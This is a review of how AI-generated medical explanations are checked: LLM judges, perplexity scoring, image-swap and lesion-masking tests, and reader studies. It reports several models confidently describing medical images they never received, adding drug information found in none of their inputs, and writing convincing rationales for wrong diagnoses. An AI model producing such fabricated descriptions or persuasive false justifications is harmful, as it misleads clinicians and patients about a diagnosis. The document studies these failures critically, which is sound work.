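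In another study, by Diekmann and colleagues, five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they gave the same label as the clinicians for 98% of answers when judging agreement with scientific consensus, but for only 68% when judging whether content was missing. Mixtral, the weakest model, matched the clinicians on missing content for only 13% of answers. A high score on consensus was easy to reach because serious errors were rare in these answers, but the models also caught almost all of 35 answers that the researchers had deliberately made false. Their weakness with missing content is unfortunate because claim checking can't find omissions either.

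Genovese and colleagues warn that a model able to write a flawed recommendation may also endorse one. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If it misread the family doctor's "?pneumonia" as an established diagnosis when writing a summary, it might well misread it again when judging the claims.

Suppose a model makes ten errors, and the judge normally misses one error in five. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the judge will miss two errors. But if five of the ten come from misreadings that the judge shares, it will miss all five and one of the others, for a total of six. Chung and colleagues didn't compare different judges, so their results can't show how large this effect was.

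Using a model from another developer as the judge should help, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes in reading. According to Genovese and colleagues, a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on general questions. In Croxford's medical study, though, single models that reasoned before scoring did better than panels. Another study found that GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when human readers preferred the human-written ones, so a judge can favour machine-written text that it did not write itself.

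### How long checking takes

Speed is the main attraction of these judges. Croxford's took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians needed about ten minutes to score one. For checking individual claims, the VeriFact study allows a rough calculation. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on three labels for each of 13,290 statements:

1,618 × 3,600 / (3 × 13,290) ≈ 146 seconds per label

Checking the ten claims in Mrs Brandt's summary would take 24 minutes, at almost two and a half minutes each. Her own doctor would probably be faster because, unlike the annotators, she knows the patient. If a system flagged two claims and the doctor checked only those, she would need about five minutes, but she would be trusting the system about the other eight.

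### Scoring how strongly a case supports a diagnosis

A single laboratory result can confirm a claim about potassium, but a diagnosis depends on the whole case. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried to put a number on this support. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the description of a case followed by "The final diagnosis is" and calculated how predictable it found the words of each proposed diagnosis:

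Perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | case and earlier tokens)]

N is the number of tokens in the diagnosis. If a diagnosis has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity is 5, the same as if each token had been one of five equally likely options. A lower score means that the model gave the diagnosis's tokens higher probabilities on average.

The researchers measured the perplexity of 11,698 diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had proposed in 2023 for 392 published cases. The median was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Within a single list of ten, the correct diagnosis usually had a lower perplexity than the average wrong one, but it was lower than every wrong one in only about a quarter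 of the lists.

Sorting the diagnoses by perplexity works much worse than keeping the models' original order. GPT-4's lists contained the correct diagnosis for 340 patients, and GPT-4 had put it first for 214 of them (63%). Sorting the same lists by perplexity would put it first for 82 (24%). Hirosawa and colleagues conclude that perplexity shouldn't be used by itself to rerank diagnoses.

One reason may be that the score partly measures how familiar the words are. "Pneumonia" is common in medical writing, so a model may find it fairly predictable after almost any record. If the word scored 8 after Mrs Brandt's record and 9 after the record of a patient with a broken wrist, her findings would have affected the score very little. Hirosawa and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for future work. They also note that doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so the text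 may contain hints of it, and that the scoring model may have seen some of the reports during training.

### Text based on another model's results

Developers can limit what the language model writes about instead of checking its free text afterwards. A separate statistical model makes the prediction, a calculation estimates how much each input contributed, and the language model only puts the results into words. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, use this design to predict poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They estimate an input's contribution by replacing its value with one from another patient and measuring how much the predicted risk changes.

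This gives the language model a measurement of what influenced the prediction, which it lacks when it explains its own answers. Like an ablation test, however, the calculation can understate the effect of overlapping inputs, and the inputs here include pain scores at four and eight hours, their average and the difference between them.

The language model can also add things that were never in the results. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predicted which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. They gave a language model the main contributions to each prediction, the patient's values, a hierarchy of medical terms, a list of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes. Ordinary code wrote the passages on contributions and values, and explicit rules governed the rest. The language model still added information that didn't follow from any of these five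 sources. A larger model was more reliable than a smaller one, which sometimes reported that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the input showed that the patient was on neither.

Another model rated the resulting text and a plain list of contributions. The text scored much higher overall (0.81 against 0.56), but almost all of the gain was in plausibility, usefulness and how well it helped a reader make sense of the case. The faithfulness scores were nearly equal (0.76 and 0.75). Chandrasekaran and colleagues still plan to have clinicians assess the text. One sample includes the claim that a patient's low oxygen is "likely due to pulmonary edema", or fluid in the lungs. The calculated contributions can show that low oxygen raised the predicted risk, but not why the oxygen was low. A reader can't tell whether the stated cause came from the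 notes or from the model's general knowledge.

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a similar system for liver disease that also retrieves passages from clinical guidelines. The language model receives the five inputs that contributed most to a prediction. On average these made up 58–73% of the total contribution, so even a perfectly accurate text would omit more than a quarter of what influenced the result. During development, Tokatlı calculated measures of text quality and had people rate the reports without knowing their origin, but did not keep the underlying records. The paper therefore rightly reports no results for the text, and so does not show whether the guideline passages made the reports more accurate.

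An accurate report of a poor prediction doesn't help much either. In a test on 121 patients, HepDecide's cirrhosis model ranked a patient with cirrhosis above one without it 81% of the time. FIB-4, a simple formula based on age and three blood values, did so 92% of the time. Only five of the patients had cirrhosis, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result gives doctors no reason to prefer the new model because it comes with an explanation.

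In *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025) add numbered citations to the explanations, pointing to the patient's documents. Two people rated 50 explanations for each of two tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the citations 4.3 and 4.0 for fluid around the lungs, but both gave 3.7 for death within 48 hours, where the ratings for factual accuracy were also lower. Yet neither rater gave the mortality explanations a lower mark for overall quality. Readers who judged these texts as a whole would not have noticed the weaker support.

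### What agreement with the record leaves open

A text that passes a claim check agrees with the record, but the record itself may be wrong. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including misdiagnoses and outdated text copied forward from earlier notes. Suppose a doctor mistakenly enters another patient's diabetes in Mrs Brandt's admission note and corrects it the next day. The first note stays in the record, so the system may retrieve it and find support for "She has diabetes". If three later notes have copied the mistake, the system may do so with more confidence, although all four entries come from one error.

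A claim check also does not test faithfulness, because Mrs Brandt's record would support the fever and the crackles even if the family doctor's letter had produced the model's answer. Petridis and colleagues print one explanation for a patient with severe heart valve disease whom the classifier placed at low risk of dying. According to the explanation, the model "likely weighed" the recent improvement in the patient's lungs more heavily than the heart disease. The cited scans do show the improvement, but nothing in a patient's record could show how a classifier weighed it.

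## Whether an explanation of an image comes from the image

The account of Mrs Brandt's chest X-ray reads "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, no fluid around the lungs." Her record mentions a fever, crackles at the base of the right lung and "?pneumonia". A model that never received the X-ray could have guessed the same sentence from those words, and it might well have been right. A correct account of an image therefore doesn't show that the account came from the image.

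### From pixels to words

A vision-language model usually consists of an encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its shapes and textures. The projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives them together with the question and any text about the patient, and predicts its answer token by token. When it chooses between "right" and "left" for Mrs Brandt, the shadow on the X-ray affects the probabilities, but so do the crackles in her record and the wording of the reports it was trained on.

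Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training does little to make a model rely on the image. Training reduces the loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. They prove that for the best possible models with and without access to the image,

Loss without the image − loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

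The term on the right is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the answer to "Is there consolidation?" is yes for 90% of the training images. A model that ignores the images and always gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question, so reading the images perfectly could reduce the loss by only 0.47 bits. If yes and no were equally common, it could reduce the loss by a full bit.

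Ordinary training also includes no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. Because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, that image will often show disease. Their proof doesn't cover this last claim, but the claim fits what happens when researchers leave the image out.

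### Right answers with flawed descriptions

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. It answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference material, but the difference was not statistically significant.

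Physicians then checked the three parts of each rationale. They found a flaw in 35.5% of the rationales for correct answers. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2%, the medical knowledge in 8.9% and the reasoning in 12.4%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause.

Some of these flaws may have been minor, because the physicians could mark a description as only partially correct for missing a small detail. Only one physician judged each rationale in the main analysis, and when a second judged 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the descriptions. But physicians who had answered more of the questions in their specialty correctly also tended to find more flaws, so those who had answered fewer correctly may have missed some.

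The text accompanying an image can often make up for a model's poor description of the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and that adding the images didn't improve its accuracy.

### Answers without an image

Later models gain more from images, but they still answer many questions correctly without them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on one journal's questions and from 87% to 83% on the other's. The researchers also selected 175 questions that clinicians considered impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% on these with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing.

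The answer options probably helped. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which suggests that it had relied on familiar combinations of questions and options. Mrs Brandt's doctor doesn't give the model a list of options. However, a referral letter containing "?pneumonia" can supply an answer just as easily. The older GPT-4o scored only 3% without images because it usually declined to answer. The test counted declining as failure, but it would have been the right response in a hospital.

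In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they had not supplied. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave confident answers more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report that found no acute abnormality, and Gemini-3-Pro described a large stroke in the left half of a brain. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

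Adding the common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence" raised the share of answers that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty to 90–100% for most models. The automatic judge counted all such answers, so some of them may not have described an image. In ordinary chat interfaces, models acknowledged the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" largely stopped them from doing so.

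The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, including chest X-rays and skin photographs, 200 times each. It diagnosed diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If Mrs Brandt's X-ray failed to upload, the model might invent a serious disease, or it might report that her chest was clear, and her doctor could then stop looking for pneumonia.

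Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays without ever giving it an image. It scored higher than the leading vision-language models they tested, and on average more than ten percentage points higher than radiologists. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model had learned the patterns of one exam, so its score doesn't show that it could report on patients. But its explanations show that a model can write detailed prose that seems to describe an image almost as easily without the image as with it, so such prose is weak evidence that the model used the image.

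Some of their other figures probably overstate how little the images matter. They report that the accuracy of every model without images exceeded the further gain from adding them. But by their own later counts, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly without images (32%), and it scored 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points. To create a stricter test, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of the microscopy questions. These questions had five options, so even if the three models had guessed at random and independently, the share removed would have been

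1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

Many of the eliminated questions may therefore have needed the image after all.

Testing a model without the image shows what it can write without it, but not whether it ignores an image it is given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell this directly from the output. Researchers have to compare answers with and without the image, but Mrs Brandt's doctor has only one account.

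### Swapping the image and hiding the lesion

Replacing an image with another patient's is a better test because the model still receives a realistic picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's, once with an X-ray for which the correct answer was the same and once with one for which it was the opposite. In a separate test, they blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed:

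| Model | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer becomes the opposite | Marked area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 30% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 18% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | 40% (only 25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen used the images, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray made them wrong. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so they didn't depend on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered yes every time.

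These averages combine findings with very different results. For pneumonia and consolidation, the systems that used the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers when the finding was reversed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of these four systems changed only 2–6%. The fourth was a classifier that receives only images. A statement about Mrs Brandt's consolidation is therefore more likely to reflect her X-ray than a statement about atelectasis.

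On questions that required the image, Gemma's accuracy was 63%, averaged between findings that were present and those that were absent. If it was equally accurate for both, a "yes" from Gemma had a likelihood ratio of about 0.63/0.37 = 1.7, which is below the 2.6 for a positive chest X-ray in suspected pneumonia.

Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 quiz questions so that one of the wrong options became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as evidence that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept its original answers, and only the 17% that were originally wrong could have become correct. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 used many of the images than that it didn't.

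Swapping in another patient's X-ray can't show which part of the image mattered, because two patients' X-rays differ in many ways. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that detected a pneumothorax (air around the lung) by relying on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model's answer would change if the new X-ray had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, so the model would seem to have passed the test.

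Hiding the lesion is a more specific test. In experiments by Lotfinia and colleagues, this changed 18–34% of the correct answers from Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, while hiding an equal area in a corner changed 3–10%. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the lesion. When two radiologists looked at the altered X-rays, hiding the marked area changed only 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Part of the finding may have remained visible, or other signs may have been enough to answer correctly.

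The radiologists were still more accurate than the models on 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. They scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored 50–73%. On another 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, three radiologists scored 59–81% and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes. The models' confidence was also no help in identifying which correct answers depended on the marked area. Gemma gave those answers an average probability of 97.9%, and gave its other correct answers 99.7%.

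### Testing a written account

The statements in a written explanation may come from different sources. "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" might come from Mrs Brandt's X-ray, while "no fluid around the lungs" might come from the usual wording of reports. A hospital could test where the second statement comes from by swapping in an X-ray that shows fluid and checking whether the statement changes.

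To test the first, the hospital could keep her record the same and replace her X-ray with a clear one. Suppose the model reports consolidation in 19 of 20 accounts of her own X-ray and 12 of 20 accounts of the clear one. The likelihood ratio is 19/12, or about 1.6. If the hospital then withholds the record and the figures become 17 and 2, the ratio rises to 8.5. The model now misses the consolidation more often, but a report of it is much stronger evidence. It may therefore be worth asking the model to describe the X-ray before giving it the patient's history. But the history also helps to interpret ambiguous shadows, so the model might need it for a second reading.

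Even a description that came from the image may have no effect on the diagnosis that follows. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Basu (2026) proposes editing a model's reasoning, such as the side or severity of a finding, and feeding it back to see whether the answer changes. If "right" becomes "left" and the model still diagnoses right-sided pneumonia, the written description probably didn't determine the answer. If the diagnosis changes to left-sided pneumonia, the description affected it, but the model could still have taken the original description from the referral letter instead of the image.

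### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training ten models on blank and wrong images as well as valid ones. Before this training, the models answered as if an invalid image supported the question in 45–88% of cases, compared with 3–18% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge was stricter than human readers.

When the researchers trained one model only on valid images, the rate at which it answered regardless of the image rose from 45% to 96%, which supports their view that ordinary training encourages this behavior. Adding blank images to the training taught the model to decline questions that came with a blank image, but it still answered more than 90% of those that came with the wrong image.

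Wrong images of the right kind remained the hardest to catch. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full training reduced the share of blank images it missed from 74% to 0.4%, but reduced the share of wrong images of the right kind it missed only from 38% to 24%. The training also raised the share of valid images for which the model failed to give an answer from 3% to 15%. If 10 of a hospital's 10,000 images were wrong but of the right kind, a model with these rates would catch about 8 of them but fail to answer questions about roughly 1,500 valid images.

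No such training can enable a model to detect every mix-up. If the hospital sends another woman's chest X-ray in place of Mrs Brandt's, the image still fits the question, and the model can describe it accurately. The description would come from the image but be false of Mrs Brandt. Checking that the name and date on the file match hers is a better safeguard than anything the model could write.

### Heat maps, words and radiologists

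Grad-CAM, the usual method for making a heat map, works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to the last layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the image. It estimates how much each region raised the score for that diagnosis and colours the image accordingly. A bright patch at the base of Mrs Brandt's right lung wouldn't show whether the system had reacted to consolidation, fluid or an electrode on her skin.

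Unlike a heat map, a written explanation names a finding, but that finding may come from the patient's record rather than the image. Different heat map methods can highlight different regions of the same image, and according to the review for radiologists, choosing the map that agrees with one's own reading defeats the purpose of checking.

Radiologists explain an image by pointing to features and naming them. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, observed 13 radiologists and trainees as they explained chest X-rays of possible Covid-19 patients. In a typical explanation, the radiologist points to "this blob", says it might be a ground-glass opacity (a hazy area) because of its shape, and then concludes that the patient may have an infection. The radiologist may add what else it could be and which scan to order next. The order matters because each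 step directs a colleague to something she can see for herself.

The explanations also varied with the listener. They averaged 110 words for an experienced radiologist, 151 for a trainee and 280 for a medical student, and students heard many more remarks about how to recognise a finding. Participants expressed uncertainty at almost every stage, so a listener could tell whether they were unsure that the shadow was real or only unsure what it meant. A listener can't tell this from a single figure such as "90% probability of Covid-19".

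The listeners in this study were imaginary, so the study shows how radiologists try to make a finding visible, not how often they succeed. A language model can also imitate the style, and could easily write "Note the hazy area at the right base" without an X-ray. But the sentence gives a trained reader something to look for, and she can reject it if there is no haze. A family doctor or a patient often can't make that check.

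### Linking each finding to a region

Developers can make a model mark the location of each finding in its report. They usually score the result by comparing the model's box with one drawn by a radiologist:

Overlap score = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

If both boxes are 6 cm wide and 5 cm tall and the model's is 1 cm too far to the side, they overlap by 25 cm² and together cover 35 cm², so the score is 25/35, or 0.71. This check detects a finding in the wrong place, and the box also saves the doctor from searching the whole image.

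But a correctly placed box can accompany a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the model draws a perfect box around Mrs Brandt's consolidation and calls it a tumour. The overlap score is 1, although the report could lead to a biopsy instead of antibiotics. A radiologist who looks inside the box will probably notice the error, so the box helps her. A doctor with less training may see a shadow exactly where the report places the tumour and take it as confirmation.

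The model also generates the box, so the box doesn't prove that the description came from that region. To test that, the hospital would have to black out the region and run the model again. Boxes can't reveal findings that the report omits, and a statement such as "no fluid" has no single region to mark.

Even the radiologists' boxes are an uncertain standard. Lotfinia and colleagues had two radiologists rate 120 boxes from a public dataset. One considered only 58 accurate, and the other only 47. Both approved every box around an enlarged heart but almost none around fluid in the lung tissue, which often has no clear edge.

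### Comparing descriptions with measurements

A separate program can outline organs or lesions pixel by pixel, a process called segmentation, and measure them. If the model writes that Mrs Brandt's heart is enlarged, the program can divide the width of her heart by the width of her chest. If her heart is 15.5 cm wide and her chest 29 cm, the ratio is 0.53, slightly above the usual limit of 0.5. This check is good at detecting wrong sizes, sides and numbers.

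Measurement is less useful for findings that depend on texture or interpretation. A program may outline the shadow in Mrs Brandt's lung correctly without showing whether it is pneumonia or a tumour. Measurements can also mislead, because X-rays taken from the front at the bedside make the heart look larger. Mrs Brandt's record mentions heart failure, so the model could have guessed that her heart was enlarged, and the measurement would then support a statement that didn't come from the image.

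### Scoring against a radiologist's report

Researchers can also list the findings in the model's account and in a radiologist's report and compare them, much as a claim checker compares a summary with a record. If the radiologist reports consolidation, no fluid and an enlarged heart, the model's account of Mrs Brandt's X-ray gets the first two findings right but omits the third. This comparison detects omissions and wrong names, which the check for boxes does not.

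However, it treats the radiologist's report as the truth. The two radiologists who read the 200 X-rays gave the same answer for only 81% of them, so a model may lose points for a correct finding. Reports also refer to things the image doesn't show, such as an earlier scan. And a model can match many reports without reading the X-rays, because a large share of chest X-rays have the same few findings. Researchers should therefore also score accounts written without the image, and credit the model only for how much the image improves its score.

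Using another vision-language model to check each sentence against the image would avoid the need for a radiologist's report. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether such models can do this, using 696 report sentences, most of them with deliberate errors. Gemma and Qwen had much higher raw accuracy than a model that received no images, but this was because they rejected more sentences and most sentences were wrong. When correct and incorrect sentences counted equally, their advantage was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant. Neither would have been a reliable way to check whether Mrs Brandt's account matched her X-ray.

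## Whether explanations help readers tell right advice from wrong

Automatic checks miss some errors in a model's text, so its reader often has to decide for herself whether to accept the advice. An explanation helps her if it makes her more willing to accept right advice than wrong advice. If it makes her equally willing to accept both, it has persuaded her without informing her. Researchers can distinguish these effects if they know which advice was right and compare two rates:

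Discernment = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Dividing the first rate by the second instead gives the likelihood ratio of the reader's acceptance.

Average accuracy can rise while discernment falls. Suppose a doctor uses a model to decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and the model is right about 80 of them. With invented figures, the results might be:

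| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Discernment | 30 points | 15 points |
| Doctor's correct decisions | 68 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The explanation makes the doctor more accurate because the model is usually right, but it also leads her to accept 14 of the model's errors instead of 8. If the model were right about only half of the patients and her acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation would lower her accuracy from 65% to 57.5%.

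Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the facts. Accepting wrong advice is not always automation bias, because a doctor who has no opinion about a rare rash can reasonably follow a model that is usually right. The bias is clearest when a reader gives up a right answer after seeing the model's, which researchers can observe only if they ask for the reader's answer first.

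### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, each with an image classifier's answer and confidence. The researchers chose the photographs so that every person saw ten correct answers and two wrong ones. Some groups also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

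A classifier made the diagnoses. GPT-4V received each diagnosis and wrote an explanation for it, so the explanation was a constructed narrative whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had seen the AI's output:

| What people saw with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
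| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes are also changes in how often people agreed with the AI. The written explanation raised agreement with right answers by 13.4 points and with wrong answers by 21.1, so discernment, the difference between the two rates, fell by 7.7 points. It fell by 6.0 points when people saw only the answer and its confidence. The explanation mostly made people agree more, and it reduced discernment only slightly more than the answer and confidence did.

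The overall gain depends on the classifier's accuracy:

10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

Compared with the answer alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would do more harm than good with any classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time.

On average, these people scored 69.7% alone and 75.8% with the AI's help. They would have scored 83.3% by copying the classifier's answers, so the averages don't show that they trusted it too much. But accuracy treats all errors alike, and a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. With help, accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so the average gain of 6 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

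The explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't in the photograph, and more often applied a real criterion to a feature that was unclear or only partly present. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a person who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find it. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

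Xu said in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article, that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". The explanation was poor evidence for these laypeople because GPT-4V would have generated a justification for whichever answer the classifier gave.

### Were the physicians resilient?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians had to name the disease in a photograph from memory and could list up to three possibilities. Without AI, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy.

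Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with a written explanation. But the difference was not statistically significant, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), Digital Health Insights' account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The experiment therefore gives little support to the proposal to stop showing users reasons, at least for physicians.

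The resilience to wrong advice is also less certain than it looks. A group that is right 11.5% of the time can't lose more than 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. And if a rash is Lyme disease, a physician who thinks it is eczema can switch to the AI's wrong answer of psoriasis without becoming less accurate. The results don't show how often physicians switched from one wrong answer to another.

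A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, because the students relied more on the AI than the physicians did. However, part of this comparison counts people as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong with a probability of

(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 78%

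The label therefore includes many people who didn't know the answer. This could also partly explain why the most deferential participants were the least accurate on their own.

Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they worked alone. A physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist, even if the explanation hasn't improved her diagnosis.

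### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result among specialists. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz without seeing the answer options. One group worked without a model. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

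Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without the model. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. The smaller gains from the answer alone and the list, compared with working without the model, could have been due to chance.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no model (points) | Agreement with right diagnoses | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
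|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues reported agreement separately for correct and incorrect explanations.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the answer alone. Radiologists who read the reasoning agreed with 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those who saw only the answer.

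Some of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from GPT-4 itself. When it reasoned step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists accepted about 90% of its right diagnoses, so one more right diagnosis could have raised their average accuracy by up to

0.90 × 1/20 = 4.5 percentage points

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of its correctness, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But it had no significant advantage when they included only cases in which GPT-4's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the answer alone and 78% without GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison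 leaves out cases where GPT-4's help made a larger difference.

The results on agreement with wrong diagnoses also come from very few cases, four with the step-by-step reasoning and five with the answer alone. Nobody recorded the radiologists' opinions before they saw GPT-4's, so a radiologist who agreed with an error may have made the same mistake independently.

The poor result for the list is a reason for caution about asking the model to present alternatives, which seemed a promising way to stop a single rationale from hiding them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses create an illusion of completeness. If Mrs Brandt's doctor read a list of five lung infections, she might spend her time choosing between them and not think of heart failure. Setting out the findings for and against each diagnosis might work better than giving a short justification for each, but this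 experiment didn't test that.

### Better rationales for right and wrong suggestions

In August 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study from Seoul National University Hospital on how the quality of a rationale affects its readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases, which included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. The researchers used two models, one right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a post on RT Medical's company blog, adds that the readers first chose a diagnosis from several options without help, then saw the suggestion and rationale of one of the two models, chosen at random.

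One patient had a lump on the front of her chest. It was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. The model's rationale described the lump's position and appearance and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis after reading a rationale that scored 5 out of 5.

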